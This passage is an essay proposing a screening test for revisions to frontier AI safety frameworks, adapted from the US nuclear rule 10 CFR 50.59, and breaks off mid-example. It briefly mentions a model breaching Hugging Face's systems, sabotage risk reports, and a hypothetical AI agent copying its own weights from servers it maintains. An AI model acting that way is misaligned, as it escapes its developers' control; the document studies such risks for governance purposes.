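# A Screening Test for Revisions to Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

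## What safety frameworks promise and how they are revised

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable of the day, states which dangerous abilities it tests for, what protections it will apply when a model has them, and who makes those decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies cover catastrophes, while other rules cover everyday harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

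In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework following the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, a meeting of governments and AI companies. The frameworks began as voluntary documents. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them, but the developers still write the text and can replace it when they choose.

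### The parts of a framework

A framework consists of commitments. A commitment is a single statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, with a strength ranging from "must" to "may".

Some commitments set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a "novice", someone with basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Other commitments govern evaluations, which are tests of how close a model is to a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. It can add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts.

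Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must put the required safeguards in place. These may include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and limiting who gets access. They also include security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any protections. Decision authority is the power to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether the framework may change. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations on thresholds and safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

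A conditional connects these parts: if a model can do X, we will do Y. Stelling and colleagues, who borrow from risk management in nuclear power and aviation, describe it as a pair of measurements. When an indicator of danger reaches a set level, an indicator of protection must reach its own set level. If the developer cannot achieve that, they argue, it should pause development or deployment. This works only if the developer writes down both levels beforehand, because a company that chooses its safeguards after seeing the test result can settle for whatever it has ready.

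Actual frameworks fall well short of that model. On 65 criteria, Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks of 2025 scores between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, in part because developers wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as large as halting development. Versions of the same policy also differ in how firmly they commit the developer to the "then". Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had already put stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, in place. The rule made an exception if Anthropic could not implement the safeguards at once, in which case it would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime.

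Version 3.0, of February 2026, loosened the link. The text now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to follow the recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. OpenAI's version 2 has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

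### One threshold, from test to release

A hypothetical case shows how the parts of a framework work in sequence. Its steps broadly follow version 2 of OpenAI's framework. A developer commits that if a model can break into a city water utility's control network without human help, the company will not release it until safeguards prevent that use.

Nobody can run this test on a real utility, so the developer builds 40 simulated networks. Its experts estimate that a model that can break into 20 of them would be dangerous in the real world. The developer sets its warning level at 10. The gap between 10 and 20 is the safety buffer, which allows for errors in the test and for the better attack tools people will build after release.

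Testers turn off a new model's refusals and give it hacking software, since a determined attacker would try to do both. The model breaks into 12 networks. The testers send a report to an internal advisory group, which can clear the model, declare the threshold reached or ask for more evidence. The group asks for more evidence. Outside specialists then spend two weeks with the model and get it into 17 networks, and the group declares the threshold reached.

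The developer now requires a filter that stops at least 99 of every 100 attack requests in a trial, and storage that prevents any single employee from copying the weights. The filter stops 96 in its first trial, so engineers retrain it until it stops 99. The advisory group then receives a report on the safeguards and recommends release. The chief executive agrees, the board's safety committee receives the papers, and the company publishes a summary along with the model.

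The developer could have released the same model weeks earlier if the framework's wording had been slightly different. Each row of the table changes only one rule.

| Original rule | Edited rule | Effect on this model | Screening question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers turn off refusals and supply hacking software | Testers use the model as customers will receive it | It breaks into 4 networks and raises no alarm | Could a dangerous capability now go undetected? |
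| Warning level of 10 networks | Warning level of 18 | Results of 12 and 17 both pass | Is the safety buffer thinner? |
| Filter stops 99 of 100 attack requests | Filter is "robust" | A filter that stops 96 may do | Are the required safeguards weaker? |
| Advisory group reviews every new model | Chief executive may skip the group for "minor" models | Only the people launching the model see the results | Has the power to decide or to check moved? |

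### The versions so far

A revision replaces one framework text with another, with or without a new version number. The Anthropic dates below come from the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, and the OpenAI dates come from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and from the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Most of the other dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study for which the Oxford researcher Louis Yiven Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks.

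| Developer | Published versions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (19 September 2023), 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Beta (18 December 2023), 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 (all before 2026), 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | 1.1, 2 (2026) |
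| Microsoft | First version, second version (2026) |
| xAI | Draft (10 February 2025), then 20 February, August and December 2025, and June 2026 |

Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 of its Preparedness Framework, though it has announced a rewrite. In May 2026 it added a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices meet new legal requirements, but it says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

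Counting version numbers misses some revisions. Zhu found nine files whose text developers had changed while keeping the same web address or version label. Two of those changes altered the substance of commitments.

### The case for and against easy revision

OpenAI called its framework a "living document" in the Beta and again when it announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The phrase is reasonable, because the first frameworks contained a fair amount of guesswork. In version 1.0 of its framework, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made it a checkpoint that prompts more testing instead. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", and that it no longer thought the abilities it had first described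 called for ASL-3 protection.

Other early rules turned out to be hard to follow. In an October 2024 review of the first year, kept on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Version 1.0 had also mentioned a sixfold buffer in scale, meaning that tests should give warning well before further scaling brought a model to the danger level. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and it conceded that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. In Version 2.0, it dropped the figure and lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that the shorter cycle had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones.

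Later thresholds have also needed fixing. In version 3.0, Anthropic defined one danger level partly by AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either twice the progress in AI abilities or twice the productivity of researchers, so version 3.1 specified the former. Three months later, version 3.4 addressed the case in which AI tools speed up research but something else slows it down, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". A developer that could not revise quickly would have kept applying a definition that its own staff read in different ways. Quick revision can also tighten a policy. Nine weeks after the rewrite, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, the power to request external review of the company's risk reports.

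In 2024 Anthropic missed a deadline and failed to establish a buffer, and the revision that followed extended the deadline and removed the buffer. The company judged that its lapses posed minimal risk, and its explanations are plausible, but a company that only wanted to drop inconvenient rules could have made the same edits and given similar reasons. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without changelogs and justifications. The 2024 case suggests that outsiders cannot always tell the difference even when a company provides both.

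Part of the difficulty is that company officers can propose changes to the rules that limit their own decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. These two officers also ordinarily make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board must approve the changes, which is a real check, but it is also responsible for the business that a strict rule would slow down, and the policy requires it only to consult the Trust.

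Developers are most tempted to rewrite a rule when it is about to bind them. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until it had specified safeguards for that level, and it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level in Astra, an upcoming model. On 18 August, after another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first Critical model.

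OpenAI had a strong reason to revise, since version 2 contained no standard for safeguards at that level. But lifting a halt required a specification that OpenAI itself would write, and the release of a finished product depended on the outcome.

None of this shows that a developer who loosens a rule is acting in bad faith. Zhu found that three-quarters of the changes he traced to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, but some of those commitments may have been stricter than the risk warranted or aimed at the wrong thing. If every revision were slow and difficult, developers would keep bad rules for longer and learn to write vaguer ones. Anthropic, for example, concluded from its first year that its policies needed more flexibility. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's version 2, calls its structure more sensible than the old one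 but says that, with no stated level of assurance for its safeguards, it "isn't much of a commitment". A developer can relax a vague commitment in practice without changing the text, whereas anyone can see a change from 10 networks to 18.

### What a screening test would add

A screening test would identify which edits to a framework need full evaluation. No AI developer or regulator appears to use one, so the design described here is a proposal. Someone would first list every material change, meaning a change to a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the person responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result. They would then ask a few short questions about each one, like those in the table above. A worrying answer would send the change to full evaluation, a written analysis to decide whether people outside the company need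 to review or approve it. All other changes could proceed without delay. In version 3.4, for example, Anthropic corrected typing errors and narrowed the group of employees entitled to read fully unredacted risk reports, and only the change in access merits a reviewer's time.

The sorting has to happen while the revision is still a draft. Anthropic has committed to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not learn of a change until that day. By then the company has made its decision, and critics can only ask it to reverse the change.

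Such a test would compare a proposed text with the previous one without judging the quality of either. A framework that had never mentioned biological weapons could pass every question if the revision still omitted them. The test would also flag a revision that relaxed one rule in the strictest framework in the industry. Judging a whole framework is a separate task, of the kind Stelling and colleagues carried out with their 65 criteria. A flag would not establish that a revision is a mistake, since the full evaluation may conclude that the old rule was a bad guess and the new one is better.

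## The nuclear plant rule on which the test is modeled

American nuclear plants have worked under a test of this kind since 1962. The regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the company that holds a plant's operating license (the licensee) change equipment and procedures without permission if the change stays within set criteria. Otherwise the licensee must first get a license amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licensee's own engineers apply the test, and NRC inspectors can check their work. The arrangement depends on careful screening. After replacement steam generators failed early at California's San Onofre plant, critics questioned how its owner had applied the rule.

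Engineers compare each change with the plant's final safety analysis report. The report describes the equipment and procedures and gives the calculations showing that the plant can withstand accidents such as a broken cooling pipe. The licensee submits it to get a license and keeps it up to date afterward.

### From a proposed change to a decision

Engineers first check whether a more specific regulation covers the change, as one does for emergency plans. Maintenance also has its own rule, and one sign that work is maintenance is that the plant returns to the same configuration afterward. If the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the license, the licensee needs a license amendment regardless of the other answers.

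The next step is screening. The current regulation, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function (the job a piece of equipment is there to do), the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation demonstrating that the function will work.

Because of the last of these, rewriting a calculation can count as a change even if nobody touches the plant. The NRC explained in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that accompanied its last major rewrite of the rule, that a licensee could otherwise revise an analysis first and then use the new version to show that a later equipment change needed no approval.

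Engineers can screen out a change that has no effect on these functions or only improves them. If they cannot rule out an adverse effect, they must do a full evaluation, according to the inspection guidance in the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001). Indirect effects also count. A safety report might describe what a pump does without mentioning its bearings, so searching the report for "bearings" would not reveal that new ones could affect the pump's performance.

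In the full evaluation, engineers compare the change with eight criteria. The licensee needs an amendment if the change would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already in the report;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already in the report;
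4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an equipment malfunction already in the report;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report;
6. create the possibility of an equipment malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel's metal cladding or the containment building;
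8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to establish the plant's design limits or safety.

Meeting any one of these criteria is enough, and engineers cannot offset a bad answer on one with a good answer on another. "Consequences" means the radiation dose to the public or to people working at the plant during an accident.

An engineer who checks only whether known risks have grown will miss the problems covered by the fifth and eighth criteria. The fifth covers new types of accident, which have no earlier frequency to compare with. The NRC limits it to credible accidents, which excludes those that would require several independent failures. A new cause of an accident already in the report does not count either. The eighth covers changes to the methods used to analyze the plant's safety. A licensee may alter part of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially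 the same", or switch to another method that the NRC has approved for that use. Results are conservative in this sense if they put the plant closer to its limit than the old results did, because that leaves less room for later changes.

Needing an amendment does not mean a change is unsafe. Before 1999 the NRC called such a change an "unreviewed safety question", but it dropped the phrase because people confused the need for a review with a judgment about safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, makes the same distinction in its *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000).

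If none of the criteria applies, the licensee can make the change, but it must explain in writing why none applies. Another reviewer must be able to follow the reasoning without consulting the person who wrote it, and the NRC does not accept a checklist as a written evaluation. At least every 24 months, the licensee sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarizes its evaluation. It keeps records of equipment changes until the license ends and records of procedure changes for five years.

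Screened-out changes do not appear in that report. The rule also does not specifically require licensees to document their screening decisions, although the industry's quality-assurance rules lead them to do so. AI developers have no equivalent rules, so a test for frameworks would need to require a record of the changes it screens out.

### One change to a control room

Suppose a licensee wants to modify its control room's ventilation, which limits how much radiation the operators receive while they manage an accident. The operators' calculated dose in an accident where the reactor loses its cooling water is currently 4 rem. The modification would raise it to 4.5 rem, and the limit is 5 rem. The dose figures come from the NRC, and the other details are hypothetical.

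No other regulation governs the change, and the technical specifications stay the same. Protecting the operators is one of the system's design functions, and the change makes the system do this less well, so the engineers cannot screen the change out and move on to the eight criteria. Ventilation does not affect whether a cooling pipe breaks, so the change does not make that accident more frequent. The new parts meet the same standards as the old ones and are no more likely to fail.

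The change needs an amendment under the criterion on consequences, even though the new dose is within the limit. An increase in dose is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the current value and the limit. The gap here is 1 rem, so the licensee may add up to 0.1 rem on its own authority, but this change adds 0.5 rem.

The engineers could redesign the system so that the dose stays at or below 4.1 rem, write up their evaluation and proceed. They could not instead adopt a new, unapproved calculation that lowers the calculated dose from 4.5 to 4.1 rem, because that would meet the criterion on methods.

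Two further cases from the NRC's notice involve an accident during the handling of nuclear fuel, with a limit of 300 rem to the thyroid for a person at the edge of the site. A plant whose calculated dose rises from 50 to 70 rem needs no approval, but one whose dose rises from 25 to 65 rem does. The second plant needs approval despite its lower final dose because the increase of 40 rem exceeds its allowance of 27.5 rem. The rule restricts how much the calculated dose may increase without review, in addition to the separate limit on the total dose.

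### Why "minimal" replaced "may be increased"

Under the older wording, a licensee needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read strictly, this covered increases too small to matter and increases that engineers could not rule out. NRC staff found that they and the licensees were interpreting the rule differently (NRC 1997). The staff considered the industry's 1989 guidance generally sound but could not endorse it, partly because of how it handled increases in probability or consequences. NEI complained that licensees were preparing lengthy evaluations of insignificant changes, and that some had withdrawn beneficial changes after learning that the changes would need an amendment.

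In March 1998 the commissioners directed the NRC staff to allow minimal increases without prior approval. The agency justified this by how it had originally licensed the plants. Its reviewers had sorted accidents into broad classes, such as those not likely to happen during the life of the plant, and had judged doses against conservative limits, so a small shift would not have changed their decision. The 1999 rule also replaced "may" with "would", which meant licensees no longer had to prove that a new accident was impossible.

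Some commenters found "minimal" too vague and asked for numbers. The NRC kept the word qualitative and left the numbers to guidance. NEI's guidelines, NEI 96-07, give several for licensees who choose to calculate. In the final draft of February 2000, an increase in accident frequency is minimal if it is no more than 10%, or if the resulting frequency stays below one in a million per year or a threshold specific to the plant. The likelihood of a malfunction may at most double, but the accident criterion can set a tighter limit. Doubling the chance that the emergency power system fails, for example, would probably raise the frequency of a total power loss by more than 10%.

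The guideline for doses is that an increase should use up no more than 10% of the remaining gap, as above, and the new dose must stay within any lower value that the NRC's reviewers apply to that type of accident. The NRC treats differences of about 0.1 rem as calculation error. It endorsed the November 2000 edition of NEI 96-07, and its 2001 inspection guidance repeats the dose rule.

The dose allowance shrinks as a plant approaches its limit, but the plant gets a new allowance after each change because engineers measure from the latest calculation. Suppose an accident has a limit of 300 rem, a current dose of 25 rem and no lower review value. The first change could raise the dose to 52.5 rem. If the licensee used its full allowance seven times, the dose would reach about 168 rem, using up more than half of the original gap. The licensee would have reported every change, but nobody outside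 would have had to approve any of them. An AI developer could move a warning level in the same way through a series of small edits.

### A separate test for the timing of hearings

A second NRC test applies once a licensee has asked for an amendment. Members of the public can seek a hearing on the request, and the agency has to decide whether that hearing must finish before the amendment takes effect. Under eCFR's *Issuance of amendment*, the regulation known as 10 CFR 50.92, an amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration" if it would not:

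- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already evaluated;
- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident;
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

If an amendment passes every part of the test, the NRC may issue it before completing a hearing. Otherwise, the NRC must complete any hearing first.

"Significant" is a higher threshold than "minimal", and the NRC intended a wide gap between them. The licensee can approve minimal increases itself, larger ones need the agency's approval, and significant ones cannot take effect until any hearing is over. A test for AI frameworks could likewise reserve the slowest form of review for the largest changes.

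The hearing test still refers to a "margin of safety", a phrase that the NRC removed from 10 CFR 50.59 in 1999. The older rule had never defined the phrase, and licensees and regulators had disagreed about it for years, since a plant has margins at every level from instrument error to the strength of the containment building. The criteria on barrier limits and on methods replaced it, and they protect the most important margins without requiring anyone to define "margin". An AI question that referred only to "safety margins" would have the same problem as the older rule.

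### The overhaul proposed in 2026

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 553-page rewrite of its reactor regulations, under a 2025 executive order that called for a "wholesale revision". Two parts of the proposal would loosen change control.

Under the first, licensees could use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions is minimal. Such an assessment uses a model that combines the likelihoods of many failures into an overall estimate, such as how often the reactor core would be damaged. In 1999 the NRC declined to use such figures for this purpose because they include severe accidents beyond those that the plant's design must withstand. Using the method would be optional, and it would be allowed only if the NRC had already accepted the model in another application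 and the change preserved safety margins and backup layers of protection.

The second part would let a licensee adopt a new method of evaluation without approval if the NRC had already approved the licensee's program for checking that such methods are credible. NRC reviewers would then spend less time on individual models and more on how licensees validate them. The agency argues that the current rule discourages licensees from replacing old calculations with more accurate ones. The other criteria would not change.

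The proposal was still pending in the autumn. The comment period ran until 31 August, and *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Nuclear News, 2026) gave December as the expected date for a final rule. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners' review at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* in the trade magazine POWER. In late October the agency finalized a narrower rule on the use of data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

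The argument about methods applies more strongly to AI. Developers replace their capability tests far more often than nuclear engineers replace their calculations, and many of the new tests are better. If every new test needed outside approval, developers would have a reason to keep the old ones. Approving the process for validating tests, instead of each test, could avoid that, but no regulator now does this for AI developers.

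### Candidate questions for AI frameworks

The nuclear industry has already adapted the rule to documents, though adapting it to AI frameworks is harder. An NEI bulletin sets out a similar screen for deciding whether plants can use new or revised technical reports on aging materials without prior NRC approval.

The nuclear criteria refer to accidents "previously evaluated" in a safety report that went through a licensing review. AI frameworks contain no safety analysis that a regulator has approved, so reviewers would have to rely on the framework's previous text and the developer's practice under it.

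There is also no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a 10% increase in accident frequency, so most of the questions can only concern whether a change would make things worse, not by how much. That is close to the "may be increased" wording that the NRC abandoned. The best way to keep trivial flags from becoming a burden is to limit what each flag requires. A nuclear licensee that meets one of the eight criteria must seek NRC approval, whereas an AI developer that answered yes to a screening question would only have to write a full evaluation. The proposed test therefore uses the substance of the eight criteria at an earlier stage.

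The criterion on new accidents is worth keeping despite the poor fit. Suppose a framework treats outside thieves as the only threat to a model's weights, and a revision lets AI agents maintain the servers that store the weights. Theft by outsiders may be no more likely, but an agent could now copy the weights itself. A reviewer who considered only the threats listed in the framework would miss this new risk.

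The question of who decides has no counterpart among the rule's eight criteria. The NRC left job titles and reporting relationships out of 10 CFR 50.59 because other regulations cover much of that subject. AI frameworks have no such companion rule, so the test needs a separate row for this question.

| Nuclear criterion | Candidate question for a framework revision | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent accident | Would a dangerous model be more likely to reach users or thieves? | Poor: there are no accident frequencies |
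| More likely malfunction | Could a test miss a dangerous capability, or a safeguard fail, more easily? | Partial: developers can measure some failure rates, such as how many attack requests pass a filter |
| Worse accident | If someone misused or stole the model, could the harm be greater? | Poor: AI has no common measure of harm like radiation dose |
| Worse malfunction | If one safeguard failed, would less protection remain behind it? | Partial: reviewers can count the remaining layers but not calculate their effect |
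| Different type of accident | Could harm now come about in a way that the old framework did not consider? | Partial: reviewers must rely on the developer's own threat scenarios |
| Malfunction with a different result | Could a test or safeguard now fail in a way for which the developer has no plan? | Poor: there is no approved analysis of failures to compare with |
| Barrier limit exceeded or altered | Has a capability threshold, warning level or safeguard standard changed? | Good for numbers, poor for words such as "robust" |
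| Changed method of evaluation | Would the same model look safer under the new tests or scoring? | Good: the developer can run the old and new methods on one model |
| None | Has the power to decide or to check moved? | Not drawn from the eight criteria |

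## Setting the baseline and listing every change

The candidate questions are all about whether a revision has changed something, so before asking them a reviewer needs a baseline and a list of every material change. The baseline is the text and practice with which to compare the proposed revision. Developers' published summaries of their revisions leave out too much to serve as the list.

### Choosing a baseline

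The previous version is the obvious baseline because it is easy to find and comparing against it shows only what is new, but its weakness appears over several revisions. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, with 40 simulated utility networks, a danger level of 20 and a first warning level of 10, revises its framework three times. Outside reviewers examine only version 2.

| Version | Warning level | Safety buffer | Rise since previous version | Rise since strictest version | Rise since version reviewed outside |
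|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | | | |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 | |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A reviewer who compared each revision with the previous version would flag all three, because each one shrinks the buffer. But each full evaluation would consider a loss of only two networks, and the developer could reply that results vary by that much between runs. Nobody would have to justify the total loss of six, which is more than half of the original buffer. A model that broke into 15 networks would have prompted further testing under the first three versions but not under the fourth. The dose allowance for nuclear plants has the same weakness.

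Anthropic's promise to pause also loosened in stages. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In version 2.0 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", a change that Zhu could not find in the company's account of that revision. Version 2.2 still required a pause in training some models until security was good enough. Version 3.0 replaced that with a promise to delay under narrower conditions. A reviewer who compared version 3.0 only with version 2.2 would be using a promise that Anthropic had already loosened as the baseline.

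Using the strictest past version as the baseline would expose the whole drift. The reviewer would have to apply it commitment by commitment, since no single version is likely to be the strictest on every point. But this baseline also preserves early mistakes. If Anthropic edited its rule on models that can copy themselves, for example, it would have to justify the change against a first guess that it has since abandoned. Developers would also have a reason to avoid making strict promises.

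The third option is the last version that outsiders reviewed. American nuclear regulation uses this baseline for quality-assurance programs, through which a plant checks its own work. Under the rule quoted in the Federal Register (1999), a licensee could change its program without approval if the change did not reduce the commitments "previously accepted by the NRC". Newer licensing rules in the eCFR use the same baseline. Small reductions cannot accumulate unnoticed, because the licensee always compares its program with a text that the regulator accepted. NEI found the rule too restrictive and petitioned in 1995 to let licensees make a broader range of changes without approval.

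An AI developer may have no reviewed version to use as the baseline. Using one would also let a developer quietly undo its later improvements. If it tightened the warning level from 12 to 8 after the outside review and then returned to 12, a reviewer who compared the new version only with version 2 would find no change.

The proposed test therefore makes two comparisons. The reviewer first lists changes from the previous version, which catches the return from 8 to 12. The reviewer then measures each weakening against the last text that outsiders reviewed or, if there is none, against the strictest past version of that commitment. This second baseline moves only when outside reviewers accept the total change. In the example, the developer would have to defend a rise of four networks in version 4, or six if nobody had reviewed version 2. Commitments that a revision leaves unchanged need no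 re-evaluation, so an abandoned early rule adds work only when the developer edits it again.

The baseline includes the developer's practice as well as the framework's text, because a developer can change what it does before it changes the text. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy named for testing how well models work on their own, without amending the policy. It believed the new tests were better but acknowledged that the policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an amendment. Version 2.0 removed the ambiguity. Someone comparing only the two texts might have taken that edit for a clarification and missed the change in tests.

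### Commitments and interpretations outside the framework

Developers make some promises outside their frameworks. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Its policy required a comparable analysis only for models that crossed a threshold in AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 because of this promise, although it had judged the model to be below the threshold. If Anthropic had later dropped the promise, a comparison of policy texts would not have revealed the change.

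OpenAI has also set out safety expectations in a separate text, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company called for structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described these expectations as initial guidelines and said it was working on a framework to codify them. A reviewer of the next Preparedness Framework should include them in the baseline as guidelines, not as firm promises.

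Companion documents are also revised, and developers do not always keep the old texts available. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that matched all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and took it off the roadmap 13 days later, but anyone can still check what it had promised. The company has been less careful with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. Zhu found a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three texts. According to the changelog, the second version revised the risk tiers in all four categories, though outsiders cannot check how.

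Developers also explain what their commitments mean in places where few people would look. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, gives an example involving Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A report on its newest model, dated the day before, stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But a reviewer would need the filing to learn that Anthropic counts expected progress. If a later version of the framework required evidence from an existing model, the edit might look like a clarification,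 but it would raise the threshold.

A workable rule is to include any text in which the company makes a commitment or explains how it interprets one, but not remarks that employees make in a personal capacity. Zhu also excluded system cards, the reports that developers publish with individual models, because they describe what a developer did at one moment. That makes sense for a study of policy texts, but a screening test should still include a search of the cards for interpretations of commitments.

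### Splitting the text and tracing each commitment

With the documents assembled, the reviewer breaks the old framework into individual commitments and looks for each one in the new text. Zhu wrote a codebook for this, and the proposed test borrows most of it. A sentence contains a commitment if the developer is its subject and it either uses a verb such as "will", "aim to" or "may" or describes a standing practice. Other people's duties, the results of past tests and background about risks do not count.

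The counterpart of an old commitment is the passage in the new text that governs the same subject, even if the developer has reworded it or moved it to another section. The reviewer then gives each old commitment one of five labels: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. "Relocated" means the commitment now appears only in a companion document or among nonbinding recommendations. A commitment that becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as weakened, with a note that the change was mixed. Finally, the reviewer searches the new text for commitments with no predecessor and labels them as added.

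A change is material if it affects at least one of six dimensions. The first and fifth examples below come from Anthropic's descriptions of its revisions, and the others come from Zhu's study.

| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |
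| Threshold or trigger | Google DeepMind's research threshold gives doubled progress over 2020–2024 rates as an example | Progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Actor | xAI commits to having outsiders test its safeguards | The commitment no longer requires outsiders |
| Strength of obligation | Google DeepMind "will" update a safety case through adversarial testing | It "may" update the case if it considers this necessary |
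| Disclosure | A wider group of Anthropic employees can read unredacted risk reports | A narrower group can |
| Consequence | Meta will not release a model at its "high" risk threshold | Meta can deploy it with sufficient safeguards |

Zhu ranked strength of obligation on four levels. "Must", "will" and "commit to" are at the top, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and lastly "recommend" and "encourage". Plain statements of practice, such as "we test every model", belong at the top level because a company that writes this in a policy is telling readers what it will keep doing. Replacing "we will test" with "we test" is therefore not a material change.

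The wording that introduces a list determines whether the developer has committed to each item. If a developer promises to test for dangerous abilities "including hacking and pathogen design", it has guaranteed both tests, even though it may run others, so dropping either one is a material change. If it writes "for example" or "such as", the items are only illustrations, and the developer can drop one without changing what it has promised. Replacing "including" with "for example" is therefore a change of scope even if the list stays the same, because the developer no longer guarantees any of the items.

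An invented passage illustrates the method. The old text reads: "Before each release, our security team will test the model for dangerous abilities, including hacking and pathogen design, and will publish the results." The new text reads: "Before each major release, we aim to test the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. We publish a summary of the results."

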